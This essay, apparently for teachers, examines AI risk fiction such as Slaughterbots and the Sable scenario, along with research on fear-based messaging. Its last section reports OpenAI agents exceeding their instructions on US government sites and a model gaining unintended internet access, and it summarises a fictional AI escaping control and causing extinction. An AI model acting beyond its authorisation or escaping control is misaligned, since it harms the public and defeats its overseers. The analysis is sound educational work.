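*Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017, keeps the robots of science fiction but has no evil machine or heroic rescue. Its weapons are tiny drones with no feelings or plans of their own, which fly up to a person's head and detonate an explosive. Campaigners made the film to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it had more than two million views within about a month.

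Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, thought it worked well as propaganda and failed as an argument. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by the think tank where he worked, he wrote that the film's "slick production quality helps to gloss over its leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it:

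- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". He didn't dispute that the technology was possible.

Stuart Russell, who appears at the end of the film, and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute published a reply. They argued mainly that a few people could launch an enormous number of autonomous weapons, because the weapons need no individual supervision. In his final response (CNAS, 2018), Scharre thanked them for answering point by point. He wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react, which depends as much on politics and sociology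 as on engineering.

In the same response, Scharre mentioned two recent attacks by armed groups and said he expected more. One used 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and the other used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Homemade drones weaken his third objection, because a group that can build its own weapons doesn't have to steal them from an army. But an attack with 13 drones is much smaller than the film's mass killings, and neither attack shows that defences are useless.

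This exchange is more useful in class than the film alone. Students could watch *Slaughterbots*, write down what would have to be true for its events to happen, and compare their lists with Scharre's. Most will probably notice the assumptions about drone technology first and the assumptions about governments much later, if at all.

### An extinction story by a critic of fictional evidence

Yudkowsky has since written a story of his own with Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In this long scenario, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, gathers resources and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as one illustration of how this might happen. They believe the outcome is much easier to predict than the events leading to it, just as someone playing a chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will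 beat them.

That is consistent with his 2007 essay as long as readers get their reasons from the other chapters. But readers may judge the whole argument by the story of Sable's escape, rejecting it if they find the story unconvincing or accepting it without examination if the story grips them. Scott Alexander, who shares much of the authors' concern and helped write *AI 2027*, criticised the scenario in his review for depending on a sudden leap in the AI's abilities, which makes it sound more like science fiction than it needs to.

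The comparison with chess also assumes that both sides start with equal resources and that the program's only task is to win. Sable starts with no money, factories or legal rights, so the story has to show how it gets them. Readers can therefore use the scenario to look for gaps in the argument, even if they think its details are unlikely. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares measured the effect of a talk and discussion about the book, so it doesn't show what the story adds.

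### Does fear lead to action?

Advocates of frightening stories usually hope that worried people will act. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth will advance a technology, and can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives.

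The centre and its partners tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take immediate harms more seriously. It also fits the co-writing experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which stories worked mainly by making an issue feel relevant to participants' own lives.

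A campaign can use such a ranking more directly than a teacher can, because the test shows which messages appeal to people, not whether they are true. The centre argues that people who worry about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce larger risks, but this depends on the law. A rule requiring companies to test their systems before release might help with both, while compensation for workers replaced by AI would do little to stop a dangerous system from escaping. Students could take a popular policy and work out which of the two problems it would address.

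Frightening fiction may also lead people to support the wrong kind of action. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. Saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it, but the result should concern anyone planning to teach a term of dystopias.

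One possible reason is that dystopian heroes often face a tyranny with no honest courts or elections, so they have few peaceful options. Students worried about AI have more, such as reporting a fault, refusing to work on a project, supporting a law or doing research on safety. Teachers who assign these stories should therefore spend time on what the characters could have done before things got so bad, as students do in the second half of the Writers Room. At Harvard, 93% of the matched participants agreed before the event that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards, but these figures don't measure what the participants went on to do.

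### When the news resembles the plot

Science fiction often features an AI that gets onto the internet when its makers didn't intend it to. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October that year after a research model gained unintended, limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

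Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), puts the decision to pause training a few days later. OpenAI made it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. In one case, they found developer keys for data held by the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being told to, posted it elsewhere on the internet. The halt was OpenAI's second in three months, after one that followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

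These incidents make it harder to dismiss one part of the stories, that capable systems can do things their developers didn't authorise and hadn't prevented. They don't otherwise resemble *The Terminator*, since nothing in the reports suggests that the agents hated anyone or tried to take power, and the company was able to stop training. To cause human extinction, a system would also need lasting goals, a way to survive being switched off and enough power to overcome human resistance, and the pause isn't evidence for any of these.

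AI companies now talk about losing control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should ensure that people keep control of their future. They called this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Critics who think talk of existential risk serves the companies' interests will notice the reason to keep building. Yet pausing training delays a company's work, so a pause is harder to explain as advertising.

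Nobody knows yet whether any of this has made the films seem less silly to the public. The surveys by Young and Carpenter, Hoes and Gilardi, and Field all took place before the pauses. Condon reported that President Trump still thought AI fears were overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A teacher can give students a news report to read alongside the fiction. Students could underline each fictional event that has a real counterpart, write down how the two differ, and say what evidence would persuade them that the next event in the plot was possible.
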